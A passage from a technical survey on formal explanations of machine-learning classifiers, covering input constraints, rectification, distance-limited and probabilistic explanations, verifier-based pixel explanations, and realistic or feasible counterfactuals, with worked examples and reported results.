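The cut was larger for forests on seven datasets and for trees on five. Forests showed the more extreme results, and they needed many more rules. The median cut across the 13 datasets was as follows:

| Maximum number of rules | Forests | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
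| 1,000 | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 11.1% |
| 100,000 | 19.6% | 13.3% |

A forest tests hundreds or thousands of different conditions, so 100 rules link only a few of them. A small tree has few possible rules. The trees for *divorce* test about two conditions on average, and their explanations shrank by 19.5 per cent at every limit on the number of rules.

Yu and colleagues also used *compas*, where their rules shortened AXps by 21 to 37 per cent, far more than here. The models and baselines both differ. Yu and colleagues compared their results with explanations that used no learned constraints, and their rules could have up to five conditions.

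The largest cuts may not be trustworthy. An average cut of 96.7 per cent on *cnae* means that a typical explanation went from 30 or more answers to about one, unless some explanations became empty. That one answer replaces the rest, much as an identification number can replace everything else about a person. The *arrowhead* and *divorce* datasets also had large cuts for forests, and each has only about 90 to 120 training rows, so many of their rules may be coincidences. Small size isn't the only factor, though, since *cleveland* is also small and its explanations hardly changed.

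Audemard and colleagues' tables don't show how many test rows they discarded. If they discarded most of the rows on *cnae*, for example, we could learn little about new cases from the short explanations.

### Rules that change the model

The same search also produces rules about the class, such as "if income is over 50,000 and the job is permanent, grant the loan". A rule like this can't be an input constraint, because it doesn't exclude any applicant. Audemard and colleagues instead use it to change the model, through an operation called rectification. In each tree, they extend the paths that lead to a refusal for applicants who match the rule, adding questions at the end so that these applicants are accepted and predictions for everyone else stay the same.

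The original loan forest refuses a 22-year-old with a permanent job and an income of 52,000, but the rectified forest accepts them. Rectification also makes {income over 50,000, permanent job} an AXp for the 33-year-old, although these conditions don't guarantee acceptance by the original forest, which refuses the 22-year-old. A lender that rectifies a model to explain it must therefore also use the rectified model to make its decisions. The cuts in the table above don't have this problem, because Audemard and colleagues measured them on the original models.

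Rectification improved the predictions on unseen data. The F-score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, rose on 12 of the 13 datasets for forests and on 12 for trees. For forests, the gain was usually between 0.01 and 0.05, but the score rose from 0.86 to 0.94 on *cnae* and from 0.78 to 0.87 on one *arrowhead* dataset.

The models also grew, sometimes greatly. With at most 100 class rules, the average tree for *biodegradation* grew from 189 nodes to about 97,600, making it too large for a person to read. The forests for the same dataset grew from about 12,600 nodes to 398,000, and the time to compute a majority reason rose from 0.09 to 1.06 seconds.

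One advantage of class rules over input rules is that ordinary accuracy tests can expose bad ones. A false class rule that makes many predictions worse lowers the F-score on unseen data. A false input rule changes only the explanations, so accuracy stays the same no matter how many people the rule wrongly treats as impossible.

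## Limiting inputs by distance or weighting them by probability

If-then rules work best on tables, where a value such as "husband" limits what the other values can be. They help little with images, because almost any pixel can be light or dark whatever its neighbours are, so few short rules about pixels hold without exception. Yet a random combination of pixels nearly always looks like static.

Two other methods can reduce the influence of unrealistic inputs without using rules. A proof can cover only inputs close to the instance, or an explanation can tolerate improbable exceptions. Researchers introduced distance limits mainly to explain larger neural networks, and probabilities to shorten explanations.

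### Explanations that hold near the instance

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* defines a distance-restricted AXp as a set $X$ of features, none of them superfluous, that guarantees the prediction for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the instance:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\|x - v\| \le \epsilon \,\wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

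An AXp limited by distance is a constrained AXp whose input constraint is "$x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $v$". The distance can be the largest change in any feature, the sum of the changes, or the number of features that change. The constraint is centered on the instance $v$, so $v$ always satisfies it. The duality between AXps and CXps still holds.

The paper's example is a classifier of three real numbers that returns class 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the ordinary AXp contains all three features, because a large enough change to any of them changes the class. If the changes may add up to at most 1, the first feature is enough. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, the sum $x_2 + x_3$ cannot exceed 3, and the class changes only above 4. Other limits give other explanations:

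| Largest total change | AXp |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | empty |
| over 0.5 and up to 2 | $\{x_1\}$ |
| over 2 | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ |

The explanation is empty in the first row because no change that small affects the prediction. So the result depends heavily on $\epsilon$, and neither the classifier nor the data determines its right value.

### Checking an explanation with a verifier

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given set has a given property, usually that small disturbances cannot change the network's prediction. To test a set $X$ of pixels, the explanation program gives the verifier a range for each pixel. Pixels in $X$ keep their exact values, and every other pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, $X$ is sufficient. Dropping pixels one at a time takes one verifier query per pixel.

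Marques-Silva's 2024 survey concludes that finding an explanation this way is about as hard as deciding whether a network withstands small changes to its input, apart from the number of queries required. That problem is NP-hard, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports rapid progress, including verifiers that compute upper and lower bounds for every neuron. Earlier formal methods could explain only networks with a few tens of neurons.

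Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use such bounds to free many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately is not enough for this, because two pixels can each be harmless alone and still change the prediction together. For every rival class $i$, the verifier supplies a bound on how far that class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. Let $b_i$ be the value of this bound for the unchanged image, which is negative if the rival is behind, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that pixel $j$ could add to it. The program can free a whole set $A$ of pixels if

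$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i$$

Suppose the only rival class scores 10 points below the predicted class, and freeing each of three pixels could narrow that margin by at most 4, 5 and 6 points respectively. Each pixel passes the test alone. The first two also pass together because they narrow the margin by at most 9 points, but the last two fail because they could narrow it by 11. FAME first frees the pixels that use up the least of the margin. It then recalculates the bounds, which are often tighter once fewer pixels remain to be tested, and tries again.

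The bounds overestimate how much the pixels can affect the model's output, so FAME's explanations are correct but may include pixels that an exact verifier would drop. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Pixels could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. The averages exclude images whose predictions could not change within these limits.

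| Network | VERIX+: pixels | VERIX+: time | FAME: pixels | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found shorter explanations on three. The exception is puzzling, because a single round of FAME left an average of only 243 pixels on that network, and further rounds should only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images.

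Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, which they believe nobody had done formally before.

### Why closeness is not realism

A distance limit can keep an impossible input and exclude a realistic one. One version, which Marques-Silva proposes in the 2022 survey, limits the number of changed features. In the census example, the impossible separated husband differs from the separated man in one feature, but an ordinary married husband differs in two. With a limit of one change, the proof covers the impossible husband but not the ordinary one. The AXp is still {Status, Relationship, Sex}, so the limit has not shortened it.

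The same happens with images. Shifting a handwritten 7 sideways by one pixel gives an equally natural 7, but pixels along its edges may change from black to white, far more than the 0.05 limit. Faint noise spread over the image stays within the limit, although handwriting would not produce it. Researchers often picture real data as a thin surface, or manifold, within the feature space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work that distinguishes adversarial examples from regular ones by their position off this surface, and distance limits are designed to include such points.

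This makes distance a good restriction when the concern is sensor noise or an attacker who can alter an image slightly, but a poor one for learning what makes an image a 7. An explanation that includes 122 of a digit's 784 pixels guarantees the prediction only for almost identical copies of the image, so it applies to hardly any other handwritten 7.

A program could instead choose the altered inputs with a generative model, which learns to produce realistic data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this for heuristic explainers, but notes that someone must then check the generative model too. Learned rules need the same kind of check, but they are easier to read than a generative model.

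### Explanations in terms of internal features

Pixels may also be the wrong units for an explanation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) explains a network's decisions in terms of its latent features, the values the network computes from an image before making a prediction. The networks compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical image parts learned in training.

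In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The weighted totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. Networks of this type usually explain a prediction by the prototypes with the highest scores, here the royal beak. But if the two emperor prototypes scored 6 and 7, the emperor total would be 137 and the prediction would change, even though the royal beak would still have the highest score. Including the two emperor scores in the explanation rules out such counterexamples, provided that all scores stay between 0 and 8.

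The proof can also skip some impossible combinations of scores. Prototypes and image parts are points in the same space, so an image part very close to one prototype cannot also be close to a second prototype far from the first. Soria and colleagues compare this restriction with Yu and colleagues' constraints. Unlike a learned rule, it has no exceptions, because it follows from the geometry of distances, but it doesn't ensure that the whole image is realistic. The names of the prototypes are also a human interpretation, so the proof establishes only that certain scores force the prediction, not that a score of 8 means the bird has a royal beak.

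### Accepting a small share of exceptions

A probabilistic AXp guarantees the prediction with at least a chosen probability $\delta$ instead of for every input. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over the feature space, and let $x_X = v_X$ mean that $x$ matches the instance on the features in $X$. The condition is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\kappa(x) = c \,\big|\, x_X = v_X\big] \ge \delta$$

and no smaller set inside $X$ may satisfy it. The choice of $D$ can reverse the result. Take a threshold of 93 per cent and two explanations:

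| Explanation | All combinations equally likely | A more realistic distribution |
|---|---|---|
| separated and male | 75%: fails | 100%: passes |
| third feature is 2 | 93.75%: passes | 90%: fails |

The first row shows the census example, in which 192 combinations describe a separated man. The classifier predicts high income for the 48 that also list him as a husband. If separated husbands never occur, these exceptions disappear.

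The second row comes from *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, which treats all combinations of feature values as equally likely. In its example, a decision tree with three features, fixing only the third feature leaves 16 combinations, and the tree gives the instance's class for 15 of them. But the remaining combination may be common. If it describes a tenth of the people who match the explanation, the probability of getting the instance's class is only 90 per cent.

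### Hard constraints as a special case

An input constraint is equivalent to a distribution that gives forbidden inputs a weight of zero, combined with a threshold of 1. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, and let $M$ be the set of those that match the instance on $X$. The probability is then

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in M,\ \kappa(x) = c} D(x)}{\sum_{x \in M} D(x)}$$

The denominator is positive because the instance is in $M$ and is allowed. The fraction equals 1 exactly when every matching input with a different prediction has zero weight. If every allowed input has positive weight, a fraction of 1 means that no allowed counterexample exists, which is the definition of a constrained AXp.

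The main definitions of an AXp therefore differ only in which inputs have positive weight:

| Inputs with positive weight | Explanation when $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|
| the whole feature space | ordinary AXp |
| inputs that satisfy the rules | constrained AXp |
| rows of a dataset | dataset-based AXp |

Marques-Silva notes that the same approach can add input constraints to probabilistic explanations, which don't have to hold for every input. One way is to count only the allowed inputs. This avoids estimating a full distribution, but it still gives a rare allowed combination the same weight as a common one.

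### Who the exceptions are

A lower threshold can remove conditions that are needed only for rare but genuine cases, which a true constraint would not do. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe an approved loan applicant whose strict explanation might need six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. Two conditions, on income and on debt relative to income, could be enough if the explanation is allowed to be wrong for 2 per cent of the applicants who meet them.

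Those 2 per cent are real people, and they may have something in common. An explanation that is right for 98 per cent of the applicants it describes can be wrong for every member of a group that makes up the other 2 per cent, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

The percentage is also only as accurate as the estimate of the distribution. If 50 known applicants match an explanation and one of them is an exception, the observed error is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from nearly zero to about 11 per cent.

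Learned rules can also have rare exceptions, but an explanation that relies on them, unlike a probabilistic one, gives no error rate to test on new data.

### Why probabilities make the search harder

Dropping features one at a time works for AXps because fixing more features can only remove counterexamples. Fixing more features can, however, lower a probability. Suppose a classifier has two features, each with the values 0, 1 and 2, and returns class 1 for every combination except (1, 0) and (0, 1). If all combinations are equally likely, the instance (1, 1) gives these probabilities:

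| Features fixed | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| first | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| second | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| both | 100% |

With a threshold of 70 per cent, the procedure cannot drop either feature from the full set, so it stops with both, even though fixing neither would be enough. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* accepts such results as "locally minimal". For decision trees, a program can find them quickly, and in the paper's experiments they usually contained no smaller explanation.

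Guaranteeing that no smaller explanation exists is much harder. Bassan and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the distribution and on whether the explanation concerns one decision or the whole model. An explanation of the whole model, called a global explanation, is a set of features without particular values. It must determine the prediction with high probability on average over all inputs.

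| Distribution | One decision | The whole model |
|---|---|---|
| independent features | hard even for a decision tree | fast for a decision tree |
| rows of a dataset | hard for neural networks and tree ensembles | fast for any model that predicts quickly |

The hardness results again assume that P ≠ NP. Global explanations are easier because fixing another feature never lowers the average probability, even when it lowers the probability for some inputs, so dropping features one at a time works again. But a global explanation doesn't explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

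In the entry for dataset rows and one decision, finding a dataset-based AXp is fast, but the problem becomes hard on the same rows when the threshold is below 1.

### Learned probabilistic explanations

Two methods from 2026 avoid part of this difficulty by learning from a model's answers to sampled inputs. Koriche and colleagues explain one decision with a weighted sum of at most $k$ yes/no features, which must equal the model's output for the instance. They draw inputs from a distribution that combines distance with probability:

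$$D(x) \propto e^{-\sigma h(x)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the number of features in which $x$ differs from the instance, so each additional change multiplies an input's weight by $e^{-\sigma}$. When $\sigma = 0$, all inputs are equally likely.

The goal is for inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance to get the same output. Minimising the error against this goal is extremely hard for neural networks, so the method instead minimises the sum's average error on the samples. Koriche and colleagues prove that the first error is at most $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the second. With four features, this factor is 16 if all inputs are equally likely but about 1.7 if $\sigma = 2$. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly close to the instance, where it shares the weakness of other distance limits. In the census example, the separated husband would still be more likely than the married one because he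 is only one change away from the instance.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for the $k$ features that best determine a model's predictions overall. Their method breaks the model down into contributions from single features and combinations of features, so it can find features that matter only together. A greedy search, which adds the single most useful feature at each step, can miss these.

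They tested both methods on neural networks trained on nine datasets, with $k$ from 1 to 5. The new method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search. The practical gain was small, because the greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest possible. On the five datasets reported in detail, one run of the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for five features, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second. The new method's formal guarantee was also loose, as it allowed an error up to 0.35 above the lowest possible, when the actual error was within 0.004 of it.

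Both the method and its guarantee assume that features are independent and that every value has a positive probability. Every combination of values then has a positive probability too, so the distribution cannot express an input constraint. For *compas*, the best three features are whether a person is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. The distribution used to choose these features gives a positive probability to people who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that assuming independence ignores the dependencies in real data, and they leave open the problem of handling distributions that can represent them.

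## Realistic counterfactuals from learned logical rules

A counterfactual is a changed version of an instance that gets a different prediction. If a bank refuses Alice a loan on an income of 20,000 dollars, a counterfactual could be the same application with an income of 35,000. People often take counterfactuals as advice, so an impossible one can mislead them.

A CXp names only the features to change, not the new values that would change the prediction. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) objects that such explanations guarantee that some change exists without specifying which. The objection doesn't apply to yes/no features, which have only one other value. A counterfactual gives the new values, and a program can check them against input constraints.

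### Denial constraints

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses denial constraints, a type of rule that databases use to catch bad records. A denial constraint forbids a combination of values, which can lie within one row, such as a Manhattan home with more than four bedrooms. Every if-then rule in the earlier sections has this form, since "if Husband, then Married" forbids a husband who is not married.

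A denial constraint can also compare two rows. One example from a dataset of New York homes is

$$\forall t_1, t_2: \neg\big(\text{type}_1 = \text{type}_2 \wedge \text{beds}_1 > \text{beds}_2 \wedge \text{baths}_1 > \text{baths}_2 \wedge \text{area}_1 < \text{area}_2\big)$$

This means a home cannot have more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another home of the same type but less floor space. To check a new home, a program compares it with every row in the dataset, so each row acts as an ordinary input constraint. For example, one row is a condo with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 704 square feet, so no condo with fewer bedrooms and fewer bathrooms may exceed 704 square feet.

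A two-row constraint can therefore replace thousands of separate rules, but a single unusual row can make it far too strict. Here, one very small three-bedroom condo rules out an ordinary 750-square-foot condo with one bedroom and one bathroom.

Asael and colleagues found their two-row constraints with FastADC, a program that searches a dataset for denial constraints. For *adult* and the New York homes, they kept the ones they considered meaningful and wrote some single-row constraints by hand. For a synthetic tax dataset, they used everything FastADC found. FastADC found 2,566 constraints in a larger census dataset, and they used a random 200 of them.

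### Repairing a counterfactual

The method starts from DiCE, a widely used program that generates several different counterfactuals for an instance and ignores denial constraints. It then repairs DiCE's output:

1. DiCE proposes a few counterfactuals.
2. For each one, an SMT solver finds the nearest input that satisfies all the constraints. Features that the user has declared unchangeable keep their original values.
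3. The classifier predicts the class of the repaired input. If the prediction still differs from the original one, the method keeps the input. Otherwise, DiCE starts again from the repaired input.
4. Once there are enough candidates, the method picks a set that is close to the instance and varied.

In the paper's example, a classifier predicts that a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet costs at most a million dollars. DiCE proposes three changes that would raise the prediction above a million:

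| DiCE's proposal | After repair | Prediction after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bed, 1 bath, 1,750 sq ft | 1 bed, 1 bath, 704 sq ft | at most a million |
| 4 beds, 1 bath, 2,365 sq ft | no repair needed | over a million |
| 6 beds, 3 baths, 4,103 sq ft | 4 beds, 2 baths, 3,075 sq ft | over a million |

The first repair undoes the change in prediction, so DiCE starts again from the 704-square-foot condo. This leads to a condo with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, which is one of the three final answers.

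That home is strange, but it satisfies the constraint on floor space because it now has at least as many bathrooms as the small two-bathroom condo. A method that looks for the nearest input satisfying a list of rules will tend to find unrealistic inputs that the rules don't exclude.

The repair step is slow. Asael and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input satisfies a set of single-row constraints is NP-hard. Constraints that hold throughout a dataset avoid this problem, because every row satisfies them, but finding the nearest input that satisfies them is still hard.

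One of their shortcuts comes from data cleaning, which corrects records that break a database's rules. If the home must remain a condo, no house can conflict with it under the constraint on floor space, so the solver can ignore all houses. On the larger census dataset, the shortcut reduced the number of conditions from 7.19 million to 246,000 and the average running time from 18,871 seconds to 334.

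HoloClean, an existing data-cleaning program, was a poor substitute. After its repairs, 89 per cent of the *adult* counterfactuals and all of the New York ones still violated a constraint.

### How much realism cost

Asael and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions for ten instances from each dataset. They asked for five counterfactuals for each instance and repeated the experiment ten times. The last column shows how the counterfactuals' distance from the original instance compares with that of DiCE's counterfactuals.

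| Dataset | Rows | Constraints | DiCE results that break a constraint | Change in distance after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 30,014 | 6 | 100% | up less than 10% |
| New York homes | 2,996 | 9 | 97.1% | down 36–45% |
| tax | 99,904 | 8 | 100% | up less than 10% |
| census | 94,786 | 200 | 55.9% | up to 31% higher |

The repaired counterfactuals broke no constraints. For the New York homes, they were closer to the original because DiCE had made larger changes than necessary. The method took up to 10.5 times as long as DiCE.

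Returning the nearest suitable row of the dataset would also satisfy every constraint. But when some features were unchangeable, this failed for 10 to 20 per cent of inputs, and on three of the datasets the rows it found were 63 to 197 per cent further from the input than the solver's repairs. Returning a real row can also reveal one person's record to another.

Four other programs, which Asael and colleagues chose because they are designed to stay close to real data, did no better than DiCE on *adult*. Every usable counterfactual broke at least one of the six constraints, and the programs averaged between 3.5 and 4.1 broken constraints per counterfactual. Either these programs are very bad at producing realistic records or the constraints are too strict. Counting how many unseen census records break the constraints would help decide between the two, but Asael and colleagues don't report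 this.

They argue that overly specific constraints are harmless because such constraints only narrow the choice of counterfactuals and never admit an invalid one. This is right for false constraints, for the same reason as with CXps, but missing constraints can admit invalid counterfactuals. On the larger census dataset, "no violations" refers only to the 200 constraints in use, so the results may break any of the other 2,366.

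### A guarantee for a whole region

A counterfactual is a single point, so it doesn't say what happens if the person follows the advice and something else changes too. Ignatiev and colleagues address this in their 2026 work on formal counterfactuals. Their explanations have three parts: a set $\beta$ of features to change, an input $y$ that supplies the new values, and a set $\delta$ of features that must keep their old values. Together these guarantee a new class $q$:

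$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \beta} (x_i = y_i) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in \delta} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = q$$

All other features are free to take any value.

Their example is a classifier with three yes/no features that returns 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. The instance is (1, 0, 0), which gets class 0. The construction combines a CXp with an AXp:

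1. Find a CXp and an input that shows the change. One CXp is $\{x_2\}$, because (1, 1, 0) gets class 1.
2. Find an AXp of that new input, keeping the changed feature fixed. Freeing $x_1$ allows (0, 1, 0), which gets class 0, so $x_1$ must stay. Freeing $x_3$ never changes the class, so the AXp is $\{x_1, x_2\}$.
3. Remove the changed feature from the AXp. What remains, $\{x_1\}$, must keep its old value.

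The resulting advice is to change $x_2$ to 1 and keep $x_1$ at 1, whatever the value of $x_3$. The other CXp, $\{x_3\}$, gives a stronger result, because changing $x_3$ to 1 guarantees class 1 whatever the values of the other two features.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using boosted trees and small neural networks. It finished every time, in an average of 2.1 seconds for trees and 0.3 for networks. DiCE took 0.5 seconds for trees and 0.4 for networks.

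The guarantee rarely required changing more features than DiCE did. The formal explanations changed about two features on average. They changed no more features than DiCE's in 87 per cent of cases for trees and 80 per cent for networks. Some of DiCE's changes were also unnecessary. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed an AXp for each of DiCE's points, the AXp left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed in 23 per cent of cases for trees.

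The regions were much larger for trees than for networks. On average, 58 per cent of all features were free for trees, or 49 per cent of the features the trees use. For networks, only 22 per cent were free, even after an extra step to find a better $y$, and 12 per cent of the explanations covered a single point. A typical explanation of a network's decision required the person to change two features and keep about 19 others as they were.

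### Adding constraints to the guarantee

Ignatiev and colleagues define all of this over the complete feature space. They mention input constraints only as related work and do not return to them in the conclusion or appendix.

The census example shows why constraints also matter for counterfactuals. For the separated man, one formal counterfactual changes Relationship to Husband, which guarantees a high-income prediction whatever his other values are. The guarantee is true, but changing only that value produces an unrealistic input, a man who is both separated and a husband. Only 48 of the 288 combinations covered by the guarantee describe a married man.

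To add constraints, we would require $C(x)$ in both searches, so that $y$ is an allowed input and the guarantee covers only allowed inputs. The solver could do this without modification, but Ignatiev and colleagues' proof that the changed features always belong to some AXp of $y$ would fail. The proof uses an input that mixes values from $v$ and $y$, and the constraints may forbid that mixture.

For example, under the separation rule and the husband rule, the man has to change Status and Relationship together, which makes him a married husband. But for the married husband, "married" and "husband" are each an AXp on their own, so no AXp contains both changed features. The proof needs inputs in which only one of the two features has changed, and the rules exclude them.

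The procedure would still give a valid guarantee, because it keeps the changed features fixed and tries to drop only the others. However, some of the conditions might not be necessary for the guarantee. This may be an advantage for advice, since the man does have to change both features.

### A realistic person you cannot become

Even a perfect set of input constraints would not guarantee that a counterfactual is good advice. Suppose a lender's model refuses a 45-year-old applicant but would accept the same person at 25. Both inputs are realistic, but the applicant can't act on this counterfactual because they can't become younger.

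No constraint on single inputs can express this. People aged 25 and 45 both exist, so the constraint would have to allow both ages, and it would then permit a change from 45 to 25 as well as one from 25 to 45. The rule has to relate the person's current values to the proposed ones.

*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, whose values make sense in the real world, from feasible ones, which the person can reach from their current state. The system accepts rules for both, such as "age must not fall" and "a higher level of education requires more than four extra years of age". These terms are not standard, and *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) swaps their meanings.

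*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out that a counterfactual's closeness to observed data shows only that it could be some person, so realism is not a substitute for feasibility, though it is sometimes treated as one. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) provide some evidence in *FCx*, where they measured how often counterfactuals for the *adult* dataset satisfied the rule that age must not fall. The rule held in 32 per cent of cases for FACE, which picks its counterfactuals from real records, 12 per cent for DiCE and 75 per cent for their own program. Their program falls short of 100 per cent because it learns to avoid violations through a penalty during training, which does not rule them out.

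Asael and colleagues avoid the problem by holding age fixed. This prevents anyone from growing younger, but it also rules out advice that takes time to follow. If education can still change, the method may recommend a degree that takes no time to earn. In one experiment, they also forbade the change from widowed to never married by giving it an infinite distance.

A solver can handle such rules more directly. Let $T(v, x)$ mean that the person described by $v$ can become $x$. Because $v$ is known, $T(v, x)$ is another condition on $x$, such as "age is at least 45". The solver can apply it alongside the input constraints $C(x)$ when searching for a CXp.

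*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) already searches for counterfactuals in a similar way. Its program uses an SMT solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, and each query halves the range of possible distances to the nearest one. Ten queries find that distance to within a thousandth of the largest possible distance. Each query includes rules about what may change as extra conditions.

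Using $T$ in an AXp would change what the explanation means. If no reachable input gets a different prediction, the AXp is empty. An empty AXp shows that the person can do nothing to change the decision, but it doesn't explain why the model made it.

Many people may have no realistic counterfactual. In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for *adult* that freeze age and sex, limit education to one step at a time, allow only certain career moves and limit changes in working hours to ten a week. DiCE found a counterfactual for 74 per cent of 1,000 people, but only 4 per cent of its suggestions obeyed the rules. Their own program's suggestions always obeyed the rules, but it found a counterfactual for only 24 per cent of people. In a separate test, allowing up to six steps instead of one raised that share to 83 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how much change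 the rules allow.

Hand-written rules about change can also be wrong. The rules in *PACE* allow each step in education to be taken in either direction, so the program may advise someone with a master's degree to go back to a bachelor's.

People seem to value such rules. In the user studies in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022), participants rated counterfactuals as significantly more feasible and desirable when the counterfactuals respected rules about cause and effect.

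The methods for learning input constraints cannot learn these rules from an ordinary dataset, which describes each person once. Two-row denial constraints don't help, because the two rows describe different people. With repeated records of the same people, a program could look for combinations that never occur, such as a later record with a lower age.
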